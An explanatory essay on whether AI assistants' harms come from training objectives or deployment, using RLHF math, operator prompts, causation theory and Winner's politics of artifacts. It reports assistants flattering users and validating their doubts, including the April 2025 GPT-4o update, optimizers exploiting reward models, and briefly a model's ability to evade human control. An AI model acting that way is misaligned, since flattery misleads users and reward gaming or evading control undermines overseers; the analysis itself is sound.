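# Which Harms of AI Assistants Come from the Training Objective and Which from Deployment

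## How an AI assistant is trained and turned into a product

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are computer programs that answer requests in ordinary language. Each is built on a large language model, a neural network whose billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine which text it produces in response to other text. A company trains the model and then builds a product around it. Assistants sometimes state falsehoods, agree too readily with their users, steer purchases or foster dependence, and people disagree about whether the training or the product causes these problems. Judging that disagreement requires knowing what happens at each step, who decides it, and how easily they could change that decision.

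In a hypothetical case, a man tells an assistant that he is about to quit his job and put his $40,000 in savings into a café. It will open only in the evenings, on a street of offices that empties at six. When he asks for an opinion, the assistant replies that the plan is bold and well thought out, and offers to help with the menu. Each of the steps described below could have produced that praise.

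### Pretraining

Training starts with a very large body of text, mostly from the internet, which software cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words). In pretraining, the model works through this text and at each point assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After "Someone opened the", an example that Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues give in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), "door" should get more probability than "chair". The training algorithm adjusts the weights to make this quantity, the log-loss, as small as possible:

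$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(w_i\mid c_i)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, N for the number of tokens in the training text, w_i for the token at position i, c_i for the text before it in the same document, and p for the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.9 for that token adds about 0.1 to the loss, while a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. A training objective is a quantity, like this loss, that training adjusts a model to maximize or minimize. This one has no separate term for whether a document is true or its advice is sound.

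The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but bad at conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, gives an example from Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush and then produced a jumble of reference-work fragments, including the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. A base model asked for the capital of France may well continue with more quiz questions.

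A base model would continue the café message the way such messages tend to continue in its training data. If people who announce a new venture online mostly get congratulations, the model will likely produce congratulations too.

### Post-training

All training after pretraining is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect example conversations with good answers, label which passages belong to the user and which to the assistant, and continue training with the same log-loss. At this stage the loss usually counts only the assistant's tokens, so the model learns to answer users rather than imitate them. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, used about 10,000 examples. Tülu 3, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, used about a million, most of them written by other models. The people or models that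 write the examples also influence the assistant's tone. If the examples are upbeat and few of them show a hopeful person getting bad news, the assistant may praise the café owner for that reason alone.

Examples go only so far, because good advice is hard to specify in advance. People find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes use of this. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to the same prompt, a rater picks the better one, and the developer repeats this many thousands of times. A second network, the reward model, then learns to predict the raters' choices. It gives each response a score r, and the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

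$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers response y₁ to response y₂ for the prompt x. Training minimizes −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where y_c is the response the rater chose and y_r is the one they rejected. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each response has an even chance of being preferred, and a response that scores one point higher has a 73% chance.

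Suppose raters see two replies to the café message, one that praises the plan and one that asks who will be on the street after six. If 73% of them choose the same reply, whichever it is, the reward model should score it about one point higher than the other. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) therefore treats any systematic bias in a reward learned this way as coming from the feedback used to train it.

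Preference optimization is training that makes preferred responses more likely. In its classic form it solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where π is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses, and π_ref is a frozen reference model. The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, which is zero when they are identical. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and an optimizer with no restraint will find responses that score well and read badly. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started.

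The starting point is usually the model produced by supervised fine-tuning, as *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) defines it, though many descriptions, including the formula from Shapira and colleagues, call it the base model. The difference matters for tracing a harm because the penalty for moving away from the starting point then discourages changes to the habits, good or bad, that the model learned in fine-tuning.

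In theory, the problem has an exact solution, in which the best π gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · e^{r(x,y)/β}. If the two café replies were the only ones possible, the reference model gave them equally often, and praise scored one point higher, the optimized model with β = 1 would praise 73% of the time, exactly the raters' split. The figure would be 88% with β = 0.5 and 98% with β = 0.25. A fair-sized majority among raters can therefore turn into near-uniform behavior in the model. Had the raters preferred the awkward question, training would have made that reply more common in the same way. Some developers skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly, using direct preference optimization, which addresses the same problem.

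Current systems supplement human raters with other sources of feedback. A language model can compare responses against written principles, as in the Constitutional AI method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, or against a checklist for the particular prompt. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgments are noisy but low in bias, while AI judgments are consistent but have biases that then show up systematically in the trained model. For mathematics and programming, developers can often use a program to check the answer or run tests, and base the reward on the result.

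Developers combine these methods in many stages. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, went through four: fine-tuning on worked examples of reasoning, large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable problems, more fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, and reinforcement learning that mixed checkable rewards with reward models for general preferences. Some developers now train several specialist models and merge their skills into one model, as Moonshot did with nine specialists for Kimi K3.

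The training objective of a modern assistant is a weighted mixture. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the questions behind the company's reward signals: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit its published rules, and whether users like them. The choice of signals and their weights shapes how the model behaves. A program cannot mark a reply about a café plan right or wrong, because there is no answer key. If a judge scores the reply with a checklist, the effect on the model depends on whether the checklist gives more points for a supportive tone or for naming the main risk.

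The developer makes all of these choices, and changing them takes time. Lambert reports that the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, a mid-sized open model, ran for four weeks on 200 processors. Pretraining is even harder to redo. DeepSeek used 2.8 million processor-hours to pretrain the model R1 is built on, about 19 times what it used for R1's reinforcement learning.

### Deployment

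Deployment covers every decision about offering a trained model as a product. The operator is the company that runs an assistant for users and writes its system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. The operator is often a different company from the model's developer. OpenAI both develops and operates ChatGPT, but when an airline builds a customer-service assistant on Anthropic's Claude, the airline is the operator and Anthropic is the developer.

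*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, allows operators to customize the assistant within bounds that Anthropic sets, and users to adjust it further within bounds that the operator sets. In one of its examples, an airline instructs the assistant not to discuss the weather, plausibly to avoid seeming to give authoritative information about delays. The passenger may be unable to see that instruction. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its own assistant, but other labs keep theirs private, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and security. Operators may also have a limited view of the system. Gabriel and colleagues point out that a company building on someone else's model may not have full access to it, which leaves unclear who is responsible for what the model does.

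A developer can change an assistant's instructions quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The company completed the release on a Friday. Late on Sunday night it changed the system prompt to reduce this behavior, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. The rollback was quick only because OpenAI still had an earlier model to restore. Producing a new model without the fault requires more post-training, and OpenAI had made five major updates of that kind in about a year.

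The table lists the main deployment decisions, using the café as an example. Actual times vary by company, and contracts or law can lengthen any of them.

| Decision | Who makes it | How fast it can be reversed | How it could have produced the praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Operator, within the developer's limits | Hours | The operator wants customers to feel encouraged |
| Persona | Developer through training, operator through instructions | Hours in the instructions, weeks or more in the weights | The assistant plays a cheerful start-up coach |
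| Memory | Operator builds it; users can often edit it or switch it off | At once for one user | A stored note records that he took earlier criticism badly |
| Interface | Operator | Days to weeks, with a software release | Small screens favor short replies, and the caveats go first |
| Session design (how conversations start, continue and end) | Operator | Days to weeks | Each reply ends by proposing a next step, such as the menu |
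| Default settings | Developer and operator; users can change some | Minutes for a user, hours for an operator | The tone is warm unless he asks for bluntness |
| Pricing | Operator | As fast as subscriptions allow | The free version runs a weaker model that misses the problem with the street |
| Advertising | Operator, with advertisers | As fast as advertising contracts allow | A seller of café equipment pays to reach people with such plans |

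Both training and deployment can shape an assistant's persona. Developers now use ordinary post-training methods to give a model a stable personality, which Lambert calls character training. In one example he gives, researchers trained versions of a small model to be sarcastic, caring or poetic, then asked each where to buy steroids. All of them declined, each in its own style. A personality trained into the weights is more robust than one that exists only in the instructions, but it also takes longer to remove.

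Best-of-N sampling is another case that is hard to classify as training or deployment. The product generates several responses to each request and shows the user only the one that the reward model scores highest. This doesn't change the assistant's weights, but it selects the response using a reward learned in training.

OpenAI draws the line between model and product in roughly the same place. Its Model Spec is a public document that describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the Spec covers the model, while features such as memory and monitoring belong to the wider system. In the Spec, OpenAI also states that it intends to optimize responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. People outside the company cannot verify that intention from a single reply.

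### Narrow and broad alignment

Researchers use the word "alignment" in both a narrow and a broad sense. Narrow alignment means training a model to behave as its developer intends. OpenAI applies a narrow standard when it treats trained behavior that departs from the Model Spec as a serious bug, because it is comparing what the model does with what the company wanted. Broad alignment means making an assistant serve its users and society, which includes choosing the right aims and the incentives behind them. Gabriel and colleagues use something close to the broad sense when they argue that assistants must respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society.

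The café example shows that a model can be aligned in the narrow sense but not the broad one. If the developer wanted candor and training produced flattery, narrow alignment failed. But suppose the operator sells café equipment and told the assistant to encourage new owners, and the developer allows such instructions. Then the model did what both companies intended, and the man may still lose his savings. A developer can also include broad aims in what it wants from a model. Askell and colleagues, for example, want Claude to avoid flattery and to avoid encouraging reliance that is not in the person's interest. A model that fully met that description would also satisfy much of the broad standard, though its training would not determine the subscription price or who may advertise.

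Data from a deployed product can also be used in training. In its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Adding those buttons was an interface decision, but once a developer trains on the clicks, that decision also shapes the training objective.

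## What it means for a harm to come from one stage rather than another

When decisions about a product can feed back into training, the claim that a harm "comes from training" or "comes from deployment" means little until someone says how to check it. The natural check is a counterfactual test, in which we change one stage, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the harm changes. This test settles some disputes about AI assistants and shows that in others the question, as people usually put it, has no answer.

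### The counterfactual test

Let H(T, D) be how often a harm occurs when a model with training T runs in deployment D. In the café case, H could be the share of doubtful business plans that the assistant praises. Two differences then matter:

$$\Delta_T(D)=H(T_1,D)-H(T_0,D),\qquad \Delta_D(T)=H(T,D_1)-H(T,D_0)$$

Δ_T is the difference that training makes to the harm in deployment D, and Δ_D is the difference that deployment makes to the harm for a model with training T. A harm comes from training if Δ_T is large in every realistic deployment while Δ_D stays near zero, and it comes from deployment if the reverse is true. Usually both stages make some difference. If Δ_T is the same in every deployment, the two effects add up and each stage has a definite share of the harm. If Δ_T changes with the deployment, the harm is joint, and its size depends on the combination of training and deployment.

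The alternatives T₀ and D₀ have to be specific. We can easily picture an assistant without memory, but without pretraining there would be no assistant. We can therefore test the claim "pretraining causes flattery" only by comparison with some other pretraining, such as pretraining on less congratulatory text.

Researchers can vary the training by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that a developer saves during training. They give the same café messages and instructions to the checkpoints from just before and just after preference optimization. If the rate of praise jumps, something in that stage raised it. To test whether a particular ingredient was responsible, the developer has to run the stage again without it, which can take weeks. Comparisons with a base model are harder to interpret because researchers have to write a special prompt to get an answer out of it, so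 both T and D change.

Varying the deployment is much easier than varying the training. Anyone who can write a model's system prompt can give it two sets of instructions and compare the results in an afternoon. If one set produces more flattery, the instructions matter for this model, but the tendency to flatter didn't necessarily begin with them, because "be encouraging" leads to flattery only if the model's training has linked the two.

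An operator can also randomly assign users of one product to the old model or the new one behind the same interface. This trial includes real users and their histories, which laboratory prompts leave out. But only the operator can run it, and if the models come from two developers, they differ in data, size and objective at once. Outsiders can usually only vary the instructions, unless the developer publishes its checkpoints, as the Allen Institute does for its Olmo models. For closed models, there will probably be more public evidence about the effects of instructions than about the effects of training.

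### Naming one cause among many

The test is a version of the philosopher James Woodward's 2003 idea that one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. On this view, nearly every event has many causes. In an example from *Causal selection in context* (2025), a fire needs oxygen as much as it needs the dropped cigarette, yet people explain the fire by the cigarette. John Stuart Mill held in the nineteenth century that this preference has no scientific basis.

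Waters (2007), in *Causes that Make a Difference*, looked for such a ground in genetics. Waters separated potential difference-makers, which would change the outcome if they varied, from actual difference-makers, which do vary in the population under study. In classical experiments on fruit flies, many things could have changed the flies' eye color, but only one gene differed among them, so that gene is the actual difference-maker. Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, replied that the choice of population partly determines which causes count as actual difference-makers. In a population where some flies lacked a necessary protein, the protein would count too.

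Northcott's objection also applies to assistants. If a product team gives all its users the same weights but gives half of them a new system prompt, the prompt is the only actual difference-maker. If a research group runs two checkpoints under the same prompt, training is the only actual difference-maker. The team and the group may then argue over the "real" cause of flattery when both have sound data and have only studied different populations.

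Everyday judgment adds its own bias. As Summers explains in *Commonsense Causation in the Law* (2018), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré found that people tend to name as the cause whatever departs from the normal course of events, and that they give special weight to free and deliberate human acts. What counts as normal depends on the setting, so oxygen could well be called "the cause" of a fire in a laboratory that takes care to exclude it.

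*Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) describes an experiment on this habit. Participants read about a receptionist whose pens run out after an administrator and a professor each take one. Administrators are allowed to take pens, but professors are supposed to buy their own. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' average agreement that the professor caused the problem was 5.2, compared with 2.8 for the administrator, even though a pen would have been left if either of them had not taken one. Hitchcock and Knobe think the habit is useful because it usually draws attention to the factor that people ought to change.

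It also makes arguments about AI harder to follow. Someone who regards training on user ratings as ordinary practice will treat it as a background condition, like the oxygen in a fire, and blame the product feature a company added last month. A critic who thinks no company should train on ratings will call the ratings the cause. The two may agree on every measurement and still disagree about which practice is acceptable.

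### Why a joint harm has no natural shares

Suppose researchers train two versions of a model, one with ratings that favor agreeable answers and one without. They run each version with and without a memory of the user's past conversations, and count how often it agrees when it should have objected. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 10% | 14% |
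| Agreeable training | 20% | 40% |

Together, agreeable training and memory raise the rate by 30 points. Agreeable training alone adds 10 and memory alone adds 4. The other 16 appear only when both are present:

$$40-20-14+10=16$$

How the 30 points are divided depends on which factor is counted first. If training is first, it accounts for 10 points and memory for the other 20. If memory is first, it accounts for 4 and training for 26. Averaging the two orders gives 18 to training and 12 to memory. This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what several parties produce together. It treats both factors alike and its shares add up to 30, but it is still a convention, and neither share matches the effect of changing one factor in this product. Switching off memory in the agreeable model would remove 20 points of inappropriate agreement, and keeping memory but retraining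 the model plainly would remove 26.

Measuring the effects as ratios doesn't let us divide the harm into shares either. Agreeable training doubles the rate without memory, and memory multiplies it by 1.4 with plain training. If the two effects multiplied, the rate with both would be 28%, well below the 40% in the last cell.

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, the geneticist Richard Lewontin explains why such divisions fail (Lewontin, 2006). If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one man only prepares mortar for the other, comparing the amount of mortar with the amount of brick would be absurd. Lewontin thought it even more absurd to divide a man's height into inches from his genes and inches from his surroundings.

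Geneticists had tried to get around this by dividing up the variation in a population instead of the height of one person. Lewontin objected that the answer then depends on who is in the population. The invented assistant has the same problem. Moving everyone from the plain model to the agreeable one raises the average rate by 11.6 points if 10% of users have memory switched on, and by 24.4 points if 90% do, though the weights are identical in both cases.

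Lewontin accepted such shares only when effects add, meaning that the difference between two genotypes is the same in every environment. In the table, this would require 24% in the last cell. He saw no reason to assume additivity by default, and pointed to data on fruit-fly larvae at three temperatures, where the survival curves of different genotypes crossed. Researchers studying assistants also have to measure all four cells before they can speak of shares.

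Testing only one change at a time can hide a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* gives a standard example in which two hunters independently shoot the same person at the same moment. The victim would have died even if one of them had not fired, so neither shot counts as a cause under a simple counterfactual test. Similarly, an assistant could flatter both because its training rewarded praise and because the operator told it to encourage customers. If either is enough by itself, deleting only the instruction or retraining only the model would not stop the flattery. Finding out what each contributes requires a trial that changes both.

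### Cause, repair and responsibility

Knowing what caused a harm doesn't tell anyone where to fix it. Lewontin noted that a simple environmental change could completely alter a trait even if its heritability is 1.0, meaning that genetic differences account for all its variation in a population. Otherwise, inborn errors of metabolism would be incurable. He was mainly arguing against the belief that if genes account for the variation in a trait, changing the environment can do little about it.

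Likewise, a training update in April 2025 made GPT-4o more flattering, and OpenAI's first remedy was a new system prompt. A harm that comes from deployment can also be fixed in training. If hundreds of operators write careless instructions, the quickest fix may be for the developer to train the model to handle such instructions better.

Identifying the stage that caused a harm does not settle who is responsible for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causing a harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal responsibility. Employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, and owners for the bites of dangerous dogs. But a householder is unlikely to owe compensation to a burglar who cuts himself on a window. Some legal theorists would place responsibility on whoever could have avoided the loss most cheaply. By that standard, an airline that could easily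 have checked what its assistant tells passengers might be responsible for an error, even if the error began in another company's training run.

Suppose the café fails. Training and instructions may have jointly produced the praise, and the operator could have corrected it the same evening, but neither fact determines who should bear the loss. The man also made his own choice, and Hart and Honoré held that a free, deliberate and informed act can break the causal link between an earlier event and a harm. His decision was free and deliberate, but it is harder to say whether it was informed, since the assistant had just told him that the plan was well thought out.

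### Whether safety is a property of the model

Some researchers think people look inside the model too often for the causes of harm and for ways to fix it. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying a context. Their main example is phishing, where an email asking someone to open an attachment before a deadline may be routine office mail or the start of a fraud. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model never sees. The only way to make the model refuse every phishing email is to make it refuse to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defenses against misuse belong mostly outside the model, in tools such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

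They also think the opposite view, that safety is a property of the model, survives because it is convenient. If it were true, a company could certify a model before release and would be liable only when its guarantees failed. Otherwise, responsibility is harder to assign. They hold that developers, who profit from the good uses, should morally bear some of the costs of the harmful ones, but that the law has no way to enforce this.

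The essay is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor make weaker claims about other failures. They accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful in any context. They also think it makes sense to study models themselves to understand what happens when people rely on flawed legal or medical advice. These limits matter for AI assistants because the phishing argument depends on information that the model lacks. The café owner's message mentions evening hours and a street that empties at six, which is all the model needs to spot the problem. Paid recommendations fall in between, because the operator knows who paid but may not put that in the prompt.

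Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system around it. That point is about where to fix a harm, and Narayanan and Kapoor grant part of it. A more serious objection is that a model can have dispositions of its own, just as a glass is fragile even in a cupboard where nothing threatens it. If a model tends to agree in every product and persona anyone tries, that tendency belongs to its weights. Trained refusals show that such tendencies exist, as in Lambert's steroid example, where the model refused in every persona.

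One of Lewontin's ideas makes this dispute much less contentious. Instead of assigning shares of a trait to genes and environment, he wanted biologists to record the norm of reaction, a table of how each genotype turns out in each environment. The equivalent for a model is its rate of harm in each deployment, which for the invented agreeable model is 20% without memory and 40% with it. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that neither figure means much until one knows which deployment it describes. But the full set of rates is a property of the weights, and the agreeable model's rate is higher than the plain model's both with and without memory. If a model's rate is high in every deployment that anyone has reason to use, training is the sensible place to look for the cause. Nobody can test every deployment, though, so a claim that a disposition persists is only as strong as the range of contexts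 tested.

Safety engineers make a similar distinction. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) use "downstream" for safety in a particular context of use, such as a self-driving car on given roads at given speeds. "Upstream" safety covers what goes beyond any one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control. A downstream assessment covers one column of the table, while an upstream assessment has to make a claim about many columns, including some for applications that no one has built yet.

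### Sorting incidents by mechanism

Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts real incidents differently, into six mechanisms. Three involve an intention to harm: harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are unintentional. AI failures include errors, malfunctions and bias. In failures of human oversight, the people supervising a system don't catch or overrule its mistakes. Integration harm occurs when a system works as intended but does damage in the setting where it is used. Hoffmann applied the scheme to 200 random entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that depends on press reports, and linked 89 of them to AI failures, though one incident can involve several mechanisms.

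None of these categories corresponds to a stage. An assistant's false statement is an AI failure whether it came from pretraining or from a bad system prompt. The praise for the café would count as a failure if nobody wanted it, and perhaps as harm by design if the operator asked for it knowing that such cafés go out of business. Outsiders usually can't tell which category applies. In 48 of the 200 incidents, Hoffmann could not determine whether someone had built a system to do harm or had misused an existing one. A counterfactual test requires access to the model or the product, but not knowledge of anyone's intentions. Intentions do matter in deciding who is responsible.

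The two approaches give different results for one of Hoffmann's own cases. Starbucks used an algorithm to set shifts according to predicted store traffic, and its workers got short notice and wildly varying hours. Hoffmann classifies this as integration harm because the tool worked as intended. But she also observes that it put cost savings ahead of the workers' need for predictable schedules. If its objective had penalized late changes, workers at the same stores would probably have been harmed less. By the counterfactual test, both the objective and the decision to let the tool set the shifts made a difference.

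### A harm that exists only across users

Hoffmann leaves out harms that don't occur as separate incidents, such as the effects of AI companions on human relationships. Sameness is another harm of this kind. If a million people ask an assistant for a story idea and get nearly the same one, each of them has a decent idea and no reason to complain. The loss is in the variety of the stories. (With questions that have one right answer, of course, sameness is what everyone wants.)

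To apply the counterfactual test here, we need an H that describes many answers at once, such as the chance that two people who send the same message get the same kind of reply. Suppose again that only two replies to the café message are possible. If a model praises with probability p, two users get matching replies with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 50% for a reference model that gives each reply half the time, and 96% for a strongly optimized model that praises 98% of the time.

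Suppose users are now split evenly between two assistants, one that praises 98% of the time and one that asks the awkward question 98% of the time. Two people picked at random will match only 50% of the time, although each assistant is as repetitive as before. If both assistants gave the two replies equally often, splitting the users would change nothing. All 46 extra points therefore depend on the combination of narrow training and one dominant assistant, which makes this a very pure example of a joint harm. It also does not fit neatly into the division between training and deployment, because an operator decides on prompts and prices, but its market share depends on its competitors and on millions of customers.

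Vishakh Padmakumar and He He tested the effect of training in 2023, in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* They had people write argumentative essays without help, with suggestions from the base model GPT-3, or with suggestions from InstructGPT. Essays by different people were more alike when they used InstructGPT, and the wording and content were less varied overall. GPT-3 had no significant effect on either. The text that people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before, so the sameness came mainly from the text InstructGPT contributed.

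Because the writing task was the same throughout, the result suggests that post-training reduced variety. It doesn't isolate the effect of preference optimization, since InstructGPT had also gone through supervised fine-tuning. It also doesn't show how much variety would return if the writers had chosen among several assistants with different leanings. Even though the narrowing began in training, an operator might recover some variety in deployment by giving different users different standing instructions.

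## Inherent and contingent harms in the philosophy of technology

To find the stage that caused a harm, we compare two versions of a component, such as two sets of weights or two sets of instructions. Some critics of AI assistants make the much broader claim that every version would cause the harm. A harm is inherent if every workable version of a specified technology would cause it, and contingent if some workable version would avoid it. Philosophers of technology were debating claims like this decades before chatbots, mostly about bridges, bombs and power stations.

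### Two ways for a technology to be political

The usual starting point is *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, a 1980 essay by the American political theorist Langdon Winner, reprinted in a 1986 book. By politics, Winner means arrangements of power and authority among people. He argues that technologies can be political in two different ways.

Sometimes a particular design settles a dispute. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on untested molding machines for his reaper factory in Chicago. They made worse castings than the old process, at higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years. By then he had broken the union, because the machines let unskilled laborers replace the men who had organized it. A design can also do harm that nobody intended. Buses, buildings and sidewalks kept many disabled Americans out of public life, mostly through neglect, until a movement in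 the 1970s got people to redesign them. These harms are contingent, because a similar device could easily have had other consequences.

Winner's most famous example is of this sort. Robert Moses, who built roads, parks and bridges in and around New York from the 1920s to the 1970s, put some two hundred low overpasses across Long Island's parkways. Some had only nine feet of clearance at the curb, too low for twelve-foot buses. Winner, relying on Robert Caro's biography of Moses, wrote that Moses chose the height to keep poor and black New Yorkers from taking buses to his park at Jones Beach.

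Winner's other category is the inherently political technology, where redesign wouldn't help because the technology itself brings a certain form of power with it. He found two versions of this claim. The strong one is that a technology requires certain social conditions, much as a car requires wheels. The weaker one is that it is strongly compatible with them. He also asked whether the conditions are internal to the working of the system, like the chain of command on a ship, or external, in the society around it. Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of claim:

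| | Internal to the system | External to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Required | The atom bomb needs a rigid chain of command | Nuclear power leads society toward authoritarianism (the environmentalist Denis Hayes) |
| Strongly compatible | Large industrial systems suit central, hierarchical management | Solar power suits a democratic, egalitarian society (its advocates) |

The atom bomb is Winner's clearest case. He thought it was so lethal that any regime would have to control it through a closed and authoritarian chain of command. A country with the bomb need not itself be authoritarian, but he wrote that democracies have to keep the habits of the bomb's managers from spreading.

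An internal requirement can still create pressure outside the system. If reactors ran on recycled plutonium, someone might steal it, and guarding against theft could lead to background checks and wiretaps for ordinary citizens as well as nuclear workers. Winner conceded that none of these measures is absolutely required, but he thought people would find the case for them very hard to resist once the plants were running.

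In the 1986 text, Winner quotes Hayes as saying that safe reliance on nuclear power might be possible only in a totalitarian state. Advocates of solar power argued more modestly that solar equipment makes most sense in small, dispersed units, which local communities can understand and run for themselves, but that nothing about it requires democracy. Winner doubted even this, and expected the social effects of renewable energy to depend on the particular hardware and the institutions people built around it.

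Winner used "required" to mean practically rather than logically necessary. A ship at sea may need one captain and an obedient crew, but a docked ship needs only a caretaker. The business historian Alfred Chandler argued that railroads needed the first administrative hierarchies in American business because small family firms could not run them. Winner left open whether workers could have managed such systems themselves. He thought evidence alone could not settle the question, because the answer also depends on which steps people are willing to call necessary. He complained that in practice any appeal to liberty or justice loses to the objection that such systems cannot be run that way.

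The definition of an inherent harm raises the same difficulty, because someone has to decide how much speed, profit or convenience a version of the technology can lose and still count as "workable".

### The trouble with the bridges

In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, the sociologist Bernward Joerges (1999) traces the story of the low bridges to two interviews in Caro's biography, one with an engineer who had worked for Moses and one with a planner who noticed the bridges decades later and measured one with a yardstick. Moses also had a practical reason to build low. Parks authorities across the United States banned buses and trucks from parkways, apparently with the one exception of the road from Washington to Mount Vernon, so taller bridges would have cost a great deal without letting any more legal traffic through. People could also reach the Long Island beaches by railroad or by a dense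 network of ordinary roads.

Joerges argued that power lies in authorization, meaning the rules about who may use things, rather than in the shape of the things themselves. He did not defend Moses, whom he called an "undemocratic scoundrel", and in a reply to critics, *Scams Cannot Be Busted* (1999), he denied that he had set out to disprove Winner's account of Moses.

Applying the counterfactual test to one obstacle at a time makes both the bridges and the ban look harmless, because each was enough by itself to keep buses off the parkways, like the shots of the two hunters. If Moses had only raised the bridges, buses would still have been illegal, and if he had only lifted the ban, they would still not have fit. Removing both obstacles would have let buses onto the parkways, but might not have changed the crowd at Jones Beach very much. Moses wrote in 1951 that an 80-cent one-way fare was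 a major deterrent and drove low-income families to Coney Island instead.

Winner's argument still holds in one respect, which is that two hundred concrete bridges, built to last for generations, are much harder to change than a parks commission's ban. An assistant's weights are similarly harder to change than its system prompt, though retraining a model takes weeks rather than generations.

Even if Caro had the story right, the exclusion would be contingent, because Moses could have built the bridges higher. Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reads Winner as separating features of a type of technology from features of particular examples of it. Low clearance is a feature of Moses's bridges, and many other bridges let buses through.

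### Whether a thing can have values

Some people reject the discussion because they think technology is neutral and only its uses are good or bad. Andrew Feenberg's essay *On Guns and other Devices* gives the popular version, the National Rifle Association's slogan that people, not guns, kill people. Philosophers seldom defend this view explicitly, but Heyndels names one clear exception, a 2014 paper by Joseph Pitt.

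As Miller reconstructs it, Pitt's argument has two premises: the claim that an artifact contains values is trivial unless people can identify those values by examining the artifact, and people can't do this. Pitt imagines a drawing of one of Moses's overpasses and asks the reader to point to the value. The drawing gives the clearance and the depth of the roadbed, but nothing marks either number as racist. Pitt also holds that a value is an endorsement that motivates someone to act. On that view, values belong to people, and different people can attach different values to the same object. For example, the football stadium at Virginia Tech stands for prestige to the university's president and for a possible career to the players.

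Miller replies that Pitt confuses whether a value is present with whether anyone can detect it. Bars that divide a city bench into single seats keep homeless people from sleeping there, and they work partly because most passers-by don't notice what they are for. Miller then proposes a way to detect values. An artifact embodies a value if it performs a value-laden function, if it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and if those features have no other reasonable justification. This is a demanding rule. If Joerges is right, the bridges fail it, because the ban on buses and the cost of building higher are reasonable justifications for the low clearance. (Miller takes no side in the historical dispute and treats Winner's story as true for the sake of argument.)

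Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes give a better example, which Miller quotes. We can describe a knife's function, cutting, without saying whether the cutting is good or bad. A sea dike's function is to protect against floods, which is very hard to separate from the value of safety. Van de Poel and Kroes conclude that a dike embodies safety because of what it is designed to do.

Klenk (2020), in *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, objects that an artifact's values would be hard to know and could not change if they depended on its function and its designers' intentions. Klenk looks instead at affordances, the actions that an artifact makes more likely in given circumstances. This is the most useful account for assistants because likelihoods can be measured, and the rate of harm H(T, D) from the counterfactual test is one such likelihood.

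Pitt could accept almost all of this. The nine-foot clearance is on the drawing, and anyone can work out that a twelve-foot bus won't fit. No single weight in a language model is labeled "flattery", but anyone with access to the model can count how often it praises bad plans. The count is the same whether that tendency is a value of the model, of its developer or of nobody. The distinction matters more for blame, where the neutrality thesis is most appealing because it stops people from blaming their tools. Miller answers that designers remain responsible even if we reject the thesis.

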